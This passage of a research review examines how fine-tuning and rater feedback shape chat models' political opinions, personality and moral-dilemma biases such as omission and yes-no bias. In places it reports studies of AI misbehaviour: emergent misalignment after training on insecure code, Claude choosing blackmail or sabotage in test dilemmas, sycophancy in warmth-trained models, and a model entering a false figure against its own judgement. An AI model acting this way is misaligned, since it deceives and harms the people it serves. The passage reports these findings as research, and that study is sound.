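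Elle also tried to change the reward models' opinions by prompting. The prompts described a person from a group, told the model to answer as a member of the group, or included a survey answer that identified the group. The effects were small, from 0.064 to 0.148 on a standardised scale, and most reward models matched the target group better without the prompt. So adding "answer as a conservative" to a prompt could not replace training on conservatives' choices, at least for these models, which date mostly from 2023.

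### What else changes with the raters

If a model trained on liberals' choices and one trained on conservatives' choices express different opinions about immigration, the raters' views on immigration aren't necessarily responsible. If neither group cares about immigration but liberals reward warmth and conservatives don't, bundling alone could produce the gap, as in the earlier worked example.

Groups could differ in their taste for length or directness in the same way. The imaginary rerun isolates the effect of rater values by changing people's views while keeping their tastes the same, but switching to a different group of real raters can change both.

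When raters write their own prompts, changing the raters also changes the prompts. PRISM asked participants for six conversations, which could be unguided, about their values, or about something controversial in their community (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, 2026).

The results of these experiments can be hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues, for example, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on different selections of PRISM's raters. One model was trained on all 1,394 raters with usable choices, and another on a panel of 145. The panel was drawn by a lottery that matched it to American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, but not political affiliation.

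GPT-5.2 used 75 principles to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions. About 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on these principles in an earlier project. The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, despite being trained on a tenth as many preference pairs.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values. That may be right, but the panel's model won 57.6% of the time against a model trained on PRISM's own sample of 230 raters chosen to represent the United States. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States. If the panel's model won mainly because it was closer to American values, we would expect the model trained on the American sample to do at least as well.

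The panel had different prompts and answers as well as different raters, and training gave each member equal weight. Any of these differences might have helped. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that the smaller datasets had changed the models more, by training those models for fewer steps and finding the same ranking. The five models they compared did not include one trained on a random panel of the same size, which would have helped show whether the demographic matching mattered.

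### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) avoids many of these complications by simulating the raters. It uses OpinionQA's survey data to work out how Democrats and Republicans answer each question. One copy of a model received feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second copy got the opposite mix. Both copies were trained with the same questions and candidate answers.

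The copy with the mostly Democratic audience tended to choose answers with relatively more support among Democrats. This held across repeated runs, though not for every answer. Stronger training on the feedback made the two copies differ more, as in the calculation with $\lambda$ above. Because the simulated audiences differed only in their political mix, a taste for warm or well-formatted answers probably doesn't explain the difference.

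The experiment is good evidence that partisan feedback can give models partisan opinions, but it doesn't show how often real raters give such feedback. The simulated Democrats' choices came from survey data on the issue, whereas real Democrats comparing two long answers may care more about which is clearer. Also, no two copies were trained separately on the same mix of feedback, so some of the gap between the copies could be random variation, although that wouldn't explain why the Democratic copy consistently ended up on the Democratic side.

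It is less clear whether such feedback also changes opinions on subjects outside the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved substantially away from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other, and neither version had a clear liberal or conservative lean.

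Terry's experiment used no raters, and a preference for a team is a much weaker political signal than a preference for a policy. But the result shows why comparing a trained model only with the original isn't enough. Training on the coastal teams had much the same effect as training on the Southern ones. If Terry had trained only the Southern version, any conservative answers it gave might have looked like Southern values spreading from sport to politics.

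## Can rewarding a personality change a model's political opinions?

Terry trained models on a taste in sport, which raters have little reason to reward. Raters do reward the manner of an answer, and people who write in a certain manner may also tend to hold certain views. Rewarding that manner could therefore change a model's politics through bundling, even if no rater cares about politics. Experiments show that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of answers can have side effects of this kind. It is much less clear that these effects are large in ordinary chat training, or that they follow the links psychologists find between personality and politics in people.

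### How bundling would work

Suppose that people who write warmly online are somewhat more likely to support immigration than people who write curtly. A base model that learns this pattern predicts text better, because a warm opening paragraph is a clue to the opinion that follows. Later, preference training rewards warm answers. The model could produce more of them by writing more often as the kind of person who is warm, and it would then also express support for immigration more often.

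Some evidence supports the first two steps. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) cites research in which agreeable people used more communal and affectionate words, such as "family" and "love". *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had seven chat models imitate people from 200,000 invented descriptions, and examined whether the themes of those descriptions were associated with particular answers on the Political Compass test. The models' answers shifted with the person they imitated, and larger models shifted more.

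The third step is the doubtful one, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it. In this example, half of a model's answers about immigration are in the voice of a compassionate writer, who is warm in 80% of answers and supports immigration in 60%. The other half are in the voice of a brisk writer, who is warm in 40% and supports immigration in 40%. Neither writer is warmer on one side of the issue than on the other. Raters reward only warmth.

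| | Warm answers | Support for immigration | Support among warm answers | Support among cool answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Every warm answer gains by the same factor | 80.3% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| The compassionate voice replaces the brisk one | 80.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The second row applies the covariance formula with a reward of one point for warmth and a $\lambda$ of 1, and support rises by less than two percentage points. In the third row, the model becomes just as warm by changing who seems to be writing, and support rises by ten percentage points. The model could also learn only to add friendly phrases to whatever it would have written anyway, in which case support would stay at 50%.

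Perfect training would produce the result in the second row, because replacing one voice entirely moves the model further from its starting point than the reward justifies. But real training adjusts weights that affect every answer, and a change of voice may be easier to learn than a rule about wording.

The last two columns show a problem with the within-style test. Support rises among both warm and cool answers when the voice changes, just as it does when raters reward the stance itself. A researcher who looked only at the chat model would wrongly attribute the effect of the voice to the raters' values. To find the mistake, they would have to check whether the reward model scores the same answer higher when its stance is reversed.

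### Compassion and politeness in people

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, including agreeableness. In *Compassionate liberals and polite conservatives*, Hirsh, DeYoung and colleagues (2010) split agreeableness into compassion, which is roughly concern for other people's feelings, and politeness, which has more to do with manners and respect for authority. In two studies, compassion was associated with liberalism and egalitarian values, and politeness with conservatism and traditional values.

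If models pick up this pattern, rewarding compassion should move their opinions to the left and rewarding politeness should move them to the right. Rewarding agreeableness as a whole might do very little, since in people the overall trait seems to barely predict politics. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) cites a study of 12,472 people in which a two-standard-deviation increase in agreeableness had an association of only .02 with progressive views.

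The human evidence is disputed. Arceneaux and colleagues (2024), in *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, point out that many studies report correlations between psychological dispositions and ideology, but that the evidence for dispositions underlying ideology has a narrow base. Bundling requires only a correlation in the model's training text, regardless of the direction of cause, and that text can exaggerate the correlation among real people. Ellwood (2021), in *Study uncovers a political stereotype that Democrats are more compassionate than Republicans*, reports on research into a stereotype that may be one such exaggeration. A model could learn the stereotype from people who write about Democrats, whether or not Democrats write compassionately.

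Polite conservatives may be a less familiar stereotype, in which case a model might learn only half of the pattern. A chatbot's politeness also differs from the trait psychologists call politeness. "I'd be happy to help" sounds like customer service, which has no obvious link to a political view.

A researcher could easily test this prediction by rewriting one set of answers to be more compassionate and another to be more polite, keeping the content the same, then training a model on each set and comparing the models' answers to policy questions. Training data that changes agreeableness as a whole would not work, because the effects of compassion and politeness could cancel out.

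### Reward models that prefer left-leaning statements

Elle's comparison of reward models with survey groups did not make clear which side of an issue the reward models score higher. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and asked it to keep the style and length similar. One pair contrasts support for a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal.

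They first scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements, and the gap grew with model size. But there were only three models, and their training data differed, so size may not be the reason for the trend.

The raters' politics could still have caused this lean, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, and four datasets: science questions, facts drawn from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw common errors from models, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean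 again usually grew with size, and this comparison is fairer because the models come from one family.

The lean varied widely by topic. Each figure below is the sum of the topic's own effect and the overall effect in the researchers' regression. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

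| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Leftover political content is a weak explanation for why training on facts about science and Wikipedia entries made models favour labor unions. A keyword search found political material in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training. Climate change was the main political subject in the science questions, yet the truth-trained models showed only a slight political lean on climate.

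The same number is evidence against a second explanation, that left-leaning statements are more accurate. Some of the statements make factual claims, such as that investment in clean energy will create jobs. If the reward models favored the better-supported side, we would expect the biggest gap on climate change. But small Pythia models may know too little about climate science for such a gap to appear.

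Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fulay and colleagues tested for it with a simple classifier that uses only single words and runs of two or three words. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, this classifier would lean left too. It did so on the model-written facts, where style may well explain the result, but its scores on the other three datasets had no clear relationship to those of the reward models. However, a classifier like this can't detect a general difference in tone. In several of the published pairs, the left-leaning statement is hopeful and the right-leaning one is disapproving. For example, one pair contrasts a statement supporting equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with a warning that such rights undermine traditional values. On taxation, the right-leaning statement is usually the hopeful one, which might be why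 the lean disappears there.

Bundling is a fourth possible explanation. People who lean left may write a disproportionate share of accurate, encyclopedic prose, so rewarding accuracy would also reward sounding like them. This fits the overall result, but it fits the exceptions only if these writers are conservative about taxes and the death penalty, which nobody predicted in advance. All 12 reward models also started from Pythia, so they may share a tendency inherited from its pretraining that has little to do with truth. Training more Pythia-based reward models to reward something unrelated, such as correct spelling, would help rule this out.

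So the experiment is only weak evidence for bundling. It is better evidence against the common inference that a left-leaning reward model must have had left-leaning raters, because the truth-trained models leaned left without any human preference data. A reward model's lean also doesn't show that a chat model trained with it will lean the same way, as Starling's ranking of countries demonstrated.

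### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest demonstrations that training a model to have one trait can also change others come from outside politics. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on thousands of coding answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers almost entirely disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was the same. The effect seems to have depended on what kind of assistant would write such an answer.

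Training a model on a narrow, harmless behaviour can also change how it behaves more generally. Terry describes a later experiment from the same group, in which training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it behave in other ways as though it were living in the 19th century.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes inside the model. The researchers have a model answer questions under instructions to display a trait, and then under instructions to avoid it. They average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other to get a direction for the trait. Movement along this direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model displayed the trait afterwards. Training on data with one kind of fault could also strengthen other traits. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths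 problems made models more malicious.

These researchers studied malice, sycophancy and the invention of facts, not political opinions. But someone could use their method to find one direction for compassion and another for liberal views, and check whether training on the first moves a model along the second. The effect would probably be weaker than in the coding experiment, because many compassionate people hold views that aren't liberal, such as wanting less immigration, whereas an assistant that secretly plants security holes is clearly a particular type of character.

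### Warmth changes accuracy and agreement

Warmth is the trait closest to what raters reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models to be warmer. They took answers from real conversations, had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on the results. They hypothesize that warm language in human writing is bundled with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model trained to be warm should also become reluctant to contradict its users.

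The warm models' error rates on questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Response length explained little of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning by itself didn't cause the extra errors. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm answers may have differed in ways other than warmth.

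These results don't show that warmth changes political opinions. A model that agrees more with its users won't necessarily shift its average stance, because users disagree with one another. Agreement doesn't explain all of the extra errors, since some occurred when the user had stated no belief, but a wrong answer about medicine isn't a political position. Testing for an opinion shift would require asking the warm and cold models about policy without revealing what the user thinks.

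Warmth also doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested this with prompts instead of training. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout cut its score on a trivia test from 73.2% to 62.0%, but telling it to be empathetic selectively produced its best trivia score. Telling a Llama model to be warm throughout halved its medical reasoning score but raised its maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the long prompt helped it to reason. Developers can apparently weaken the link between a trait and its side effects by specifying when the trait is appropriate, at least in a prompt.

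### Country music and wellness prose

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come much closer to a direct test of personality and politics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, most of them in matched versions. One pair used 100 questions about music, such as a request for a song for a long highway drive. The answers favoured country music in one version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Neither version mentioned a party, a politician or a policy.

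Another GPT-4.1 model, acting as judge, then placed the answers to unrelated questions on a left-right scale. The model trained on country music moved to the right on most topics, and its counterpart moved to the left. On questions designed to draw out far-right views, the judge rated the country model's answers 0.65 out of 1 for extremity and the original model's 0.09.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that political scores change significantly even after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as classification and summarization. But a general effect of fine-tuning wouldn't move the two music models in opposite directions.

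Music may have worked when sports teams didn't because Terry's training answers were just team names, while the music answers were conversational and had room for a recognisable voice. Terry also suggests that the sports models may mostly have learned to express opinions at all, or lost some coherence. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the training answers in the usual tone of an AI assistant, keeping their content and structure, the political shifts became smaller, which gives some support to the idea that voice matters. This counts against bundling as an explanation of chat models' opinions, because raters mostly choose between answers that already sound like an assistant.

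The voices didn't always move a model's opinions consistently left or right. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music became hostile to transgender people but moved to the left on the environment. This would be expected if the model had learned a type of person rather than a political direction. It can therefore be hard to predict from the trait alone how a group of opinions will shift.

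Economics produced the most systematic results. On a left-right scale of length 1, left-leaning answers to economics questions moved the model's views on other subjects 0.168 to the left, and right-leaning answers moved them 0.186 to the right. Polished advice on workplace problems, which tended to explain individual complaints in terms of systems and structures, moved them 0.152 to the left. These answers took positions, so a stance on one subject spread to others. A rater with firm views on economics could have the same effect. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model to the right, perhaps because just sounding like an economist has political associations.

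The food safety comparison best separates tone from content. Graham and colleagues rewrote scientifically accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination, but kept the facts the same. The model trained on these answers challenged dangerous delusions less firmly (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.74), and the judge rated it more credulous about health, hiring and the weather. But the judge's scores also rose by 0.27 on control questions that should be unrelated to credulity, so part of the apparent change in belief is probably the judge reacting to the wellness voice. The weaker challenge to delusions is more convincing evidence of a change, but like the changes in the warmth experiment, it concerns agreement and accuracy, not political opinion.

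The political results depend less on a judge. The same pattern appeared when the models chose between two options and the researchers counted the letters they chose. The shifts on OpinionQA were small. A score of partisan lean moved from +.05 to +.07 after left-leaning training and to +.01 after right-leaning training. The effect was also weaker in Gemma 3, where the economics data moved views by 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right.

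These results all come from supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so using it to train a model to favour country music or compassion might affect the model's political opinions less.

### How far character training carries over

Developers often want character training to generalize beyond the training examples, but find this difficult to achieve. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from choosing blackmail, sabotage or false accusations in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

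More surprisingly, a much smaller dataset with no such dilemmas did as well. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the assistant gave thoughtful replies. This training also improved the model's scores on a broader assessment of its conduct, while training on the fictional dilemmas tended to improve the test results but little else. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

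Kutasov and colleagues studied conduct, not politics, and got their best results by teaching principles that apply almost anywhere. But they also found that examples of good behaviour carried over poorly when they lacked reasons, and raters give no reasons when they click on the answer they prefer. A model rewarded for a warm answer over a cool one may therefore learn about warmth in similar conversations without learning much about the sort of person who is warm.

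A model's character can also depend on the role it is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A shift in political opinions might likewise appear when a survey addresses the assistant but not when the same model writes a short story or an op-ed.

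Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is no more confident. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This happens even though Anthropic trains that character deliberately, with far more data than Graham and colleagues used.

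The variety of the training data may explain some of the difference. A model trained only on 200 economics answers can fit them by answering like a certain kind of economist in every conversation. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only 2 of 10 topics. Ordinary chat training covers far more subjects than either mixture, so a rater's preference for a certain personality competes with many more influences.

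## Why do chat models favour inaction and the answer no in moral dilemmas?

Researchers can distinguish a model's opinions from its answering habits more easily with some moral dilemmas than with political questions, because they can offer the same two outcomes twice and change only which one follows if nobody acts. In such tests, many chat models lean towards doing nothing and towards the word "no", although the lean varies greatly between models and wordings.

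### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must say whether it would tell the friend to euthanize the deer. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model must say whether it would stop them.

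A model that thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and one that thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it can't express a steady preference for either outcome. Lee and colleagues count this pattern as omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. They count "yes" both times as action bias.

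But "no" means doing nothing in both questions, so a model might give that answer twice only because it tends to say "no". This second tendency is yes-no bias. Separating the two requires extra questions in which doing nothing is the "yes" answer. Here is how four imaginary respondents would answer:

| Question | Wants the deer put down | Wants the deer kept alive | Prefers not to act | Tends to say "no" |
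|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting: tell them to do it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Friend is waiting: leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friend is about to act: stop them? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: let them go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, OMIT, asks only the first and third questions, where the last two respondents look the same.

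Omission bias also differs from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ritov and Baron with separating the two in experiments on people in 1992. In the second version of the dilemma, a respondent with status quo bias would stop the friend, because the deer is still alive.

### Comparing chat models with people

In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According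 to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and found the same omission bias. They also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards "no". In the third study, with 491 people, they found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

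In one example, a person is on an important call and their roommate has a serious problem. A model may say "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on the call instead of helping. The second "no" means leaving the call, so a preference for inaction can't explain the contradiction. In the Reddit scenarios, the yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the lean towards "no".

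### How often models say "no" twice

OMIT has 218 pairs of questions like the two about the deer. Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas and had GPT-5 write two versions of each. Another model then answered them from the viewpoint of each of five moral philosophies, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The researchers kept a dilemma only if at least one philosophy consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

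This selection makes the bias look more common than it would in a random set of dilemmas. On average, the eight models in the main test answered "no" twice on about 30% of the selected pairs and 17% of a random sample of all the usable pairs.

A model that answered by coin flip would say "no" both times in 25% of cases, but it would say "yes" both times just as often. The last column of this table, calculated from the two rates, shows the overall lean. A model that favoured neither word would be at 50%.

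| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Share of all answers that are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 42% |

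The larger model had the lower omission rate in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. In the third family, Qwen 3.5, the rate was 27.4% for the smaller model and 16.5% for the larger. They caution that the models in a family may also differ in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-lowest rate of the 13 models tested, but only because it leaned towards acting. GPT-4o had no clear lean, even though it was one of the models in which Cheung and colleagues reported a strong omission bias, so the choice of dilemmas evidently matters a great deal.

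### What attracts a model to "no"

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models, including several newer than those in OMIT, on 20 established dilemmas. Huang kept each story fixed and varied only the question, for example by asking whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it. This tests for yes-no bias but not omission bias.

Each dilemma offers a course with greater overall benefit and one that follows a moral rule. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model picks the beneficial course when "yes" stands for it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" stands for it. Huang then calculates

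$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance $z$ is positive if the model favours the beneficial course, and $b$ is negative if the model leans towards "no". Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked if it approves of the beneficial course and 20% of the time when asked if it opposes it. Then $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.8, so $z$ is 0.1 and $b$ is −0.5. The model slightly favours the beneficial course, but its tendency to say "no" is much stronger.

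When "yes" came before "no" in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $b$ of −0.91 without reasoning, close to the lowest possible value. Reversing the order of the options showed that −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a tendency to pick the last option, the kind of presentation effect that Oh and Demberg also found. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, the model showed no significant preference for rejecting proposals, so the −0.70 reflected a bias towards the word "no" rather than towards caution.

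Some newer models had a different bias. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning barely leaned towards "yes" or "no" ($b$ = −0.08), but with neutral labels it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict (+0.42). Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured the affirmative with neutral labels, though less strongly. Chat models therefore don't all tend to say "no".

Huang also let the models answer in their own words, and had other models record which course they chose. The answers took a clear side 97.5% of the time. These stances agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of each course, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models have fairly stable moral stances, which a yes-or-no question can hide.

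A general habit of saying "no" should also appear outside moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five chat models pairs of opposite questions about legal texts, for instance whether they agreed that a clause was valid and whether they disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but the published counts don't support this. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so half its answers would be "no". GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time, but the other four models did so only 35–40% of the time, which is a lean towards "yes".

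Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often each model had called a clause void when offered the words "valid" and "void". This baseline works for the question about agreeing, where "no" means void, but not for the question about disagreeing, where "no" means valid.

### Does chat training cause the biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Meta's chat version was biased towards both inaction and answering no. The pretrained model showed neither bias, and the same was true of Centaur, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama on about 10 million human choices from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. Dolan quotes Maier as attributing them to alignment with "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

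Centaur is a useful control because it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases. But it was trained to imitate people, who don't share the chat models' lean towards "no", so its training could have removed any such lean in the base model. The comparison also treats chat training as one step, although Meta's chat version was trained on example answers, preference data and safety material, any of which could be responsible. For example, a model that sees many example answers declining dangerous requests might learn that "no" is the safe reply to any difficult question.

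Raters could contribute to both biases without wanting either. A rater who sees only the first version of the deer dilemma may find "no" prudent, and another who sees only the second may too, so neither sees the contradiction. Maier therefore argues that rating answers individually can't reveal such biases. But it isn't clear that raters reward caution. Voters on LMArena penalised cautious framing, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred answers that refused unethical requests.

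Chat training may also have strengthened a lean that was already there. Huang uses this formula for the two probabilities:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance, $m$ is the pull of the wording, and a smaller $s$ means a more decisive model. Suppose a model has no stance ($\theta = 0$) and a slight pull towards "no" ($m = -0.1$). If $s$ is 0.5, it picks the beneficial course 45% of the time when "yes" means choosing that course and 55% when "no" does, a gap of 10 points. If training lowers $s$ to 0.05, the figures become 12% and 88%, a gap of 76 points, although the pull hasn't changed.

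A small study could easily miss the first gap but would certainly find the second. Base models often spread their probability across the options, so the pretrained Llama may already have had a lean that chat training made visible. Estimating $m$ and $s$ separately for the base and chat models would show whether this happened.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes a better comparison, between two chat models that different developers built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Each model first judged what a person should do, and later had to choose in that person's place. In one scenario, an employee can report a hospital's true average waiting time of 38 minutes, or a false 29 minutes that earns a bonus and protects jobs. Meta's chat model acted against its own judgement more often under such pressure than without it. Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed no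 detectable difference.

This experiment shows that the same base model can behave differently in moral situations depending on how a developer trains it for chat, though it didn't measure omission bias. It also gives some evidence about preference data, because in Olmo 3 the gap between judgement and action was already present after SFT and DPO did not widen it. Repeating the OMIT test on Tulu 3 and on Meta's chat model would show whether omission bias also depends on the developer's methods.

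The format of the prompt can easily distort such comparisons. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the markers that normally structure a conversation, the gap reversed in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 in scenarios without pressure, but not in Meta's model. Base models have no such markers, so a study that gives a base model and a chat model the same plain text may be testing the chat model under unusual conditions.

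### Could caution about acting be a value?

There are respectable reasons to be reluctant to act. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and *CORDA* (2026) reports that chat models by default avoid causing direct harm even when this doesn't minimise total harm. A driver who believes one shouldn't interfere without a strong reason could also consistently answer "no" twice, refusing both to give the order and to overrule a friend. Both answers could express a moral view about the driver's own role rather than a preference about the deer.

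A different kind of caution aims to avoid irreversible mistakes. By that standard, the driver should not order the killing but should stop the friend, because both options stay open only while the deer is alive. This kind of caution therefore can't explain answering "no" twice.

A considered principle of non-interference should usually survive reflection. Lee and colleagues tested this by telling the models to reason step by step before answering, and the average rate of answering "no" twice fell from 30% to 14%. Of 517 cases where a model had originally answered "no" twice, 52% changed to a consistent preference for one outcome, 14% changed to "yes" twice, and 34% stayed the same. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect a real principle, but most of the original answers apparently didn't.

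Other prompts had erratic effects. The average rate rose to 57% when the models had to imagine the reversed dilemma before giving a final answer. Stating a moral principle first lowered the average to 21%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49% to 90%. It is hard to see why a settled value would vary this way with the prompt.

Reluctance to act in a dilemma also doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere. In the hospital scenario, Olmo 3 answered that the employee should report the true waiting time, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 trials, even though it could have asked for an extension. Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios test honesty and rule-following and don't directly test non-interference, but a model that was generally cautious about acting would probably have asked for more time.

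Even if some raters reward caution, we can't tell from their choices whether they hold a principle or find careful-sounding advice reassuring. A researcher could show the same raters both versions of the deer dilemma, with equally careful-sounding answers for and against acting. Raters who believe in non-interference would choose inaction both times, while those who only like a careful tone would have no reason to prefer it.

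### The harder case of altruism

Cheung and colleagues found that chat models were more altruistic than people in collective action problems. Changing the wording shows that some, but not all, of this difference comes from a preference for inaction. 404 Media reports that people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required them to act. The four models chose to help about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. In the roommate example, helping requires action if the call is under way, but not if the call hasn't started and the roommate is already in the room.

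A model whose only tendency was to avoid acting would help nearly always in one version and almost never in the other, averaging 50%. The models averaged about 75%. So if the versions are otherwise comparable, roughly 25 points of altruism remain after balancing them.

This remainder looks more like a substantive preference, but the test can't show where it came from. Raters may value generosity. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic may also have written it into their example answers. Or raters may like how generous advice sounds, since a recommendation to donate seems kind and neither the model nor the rater has to give any money. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking raters to choose between curt advice to be generous and warm advice to be selfish. To find out how much of the altruism was there before chat training, they would also need to give base models the collective action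 problems, with helping as the active choice in half of them.

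## At which stage of training do opinions move?

Raters' choices enter training during preference optimisation, which comes after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so they can't explain opinion shifts that have already happened by the end of fine-tuning. Researchers can check when opinions shift by saving copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and asking each copy the same questions. In the open models they have studied this way, supervised fine-tuning usually moves opinions more than preference optimisation does. But the later stages sometimes matter a good deal, and many of the example answers come from older chat models that raters helped to train, so raters may also influence opinions indirectly through fine-tuning.

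### What the example answers did

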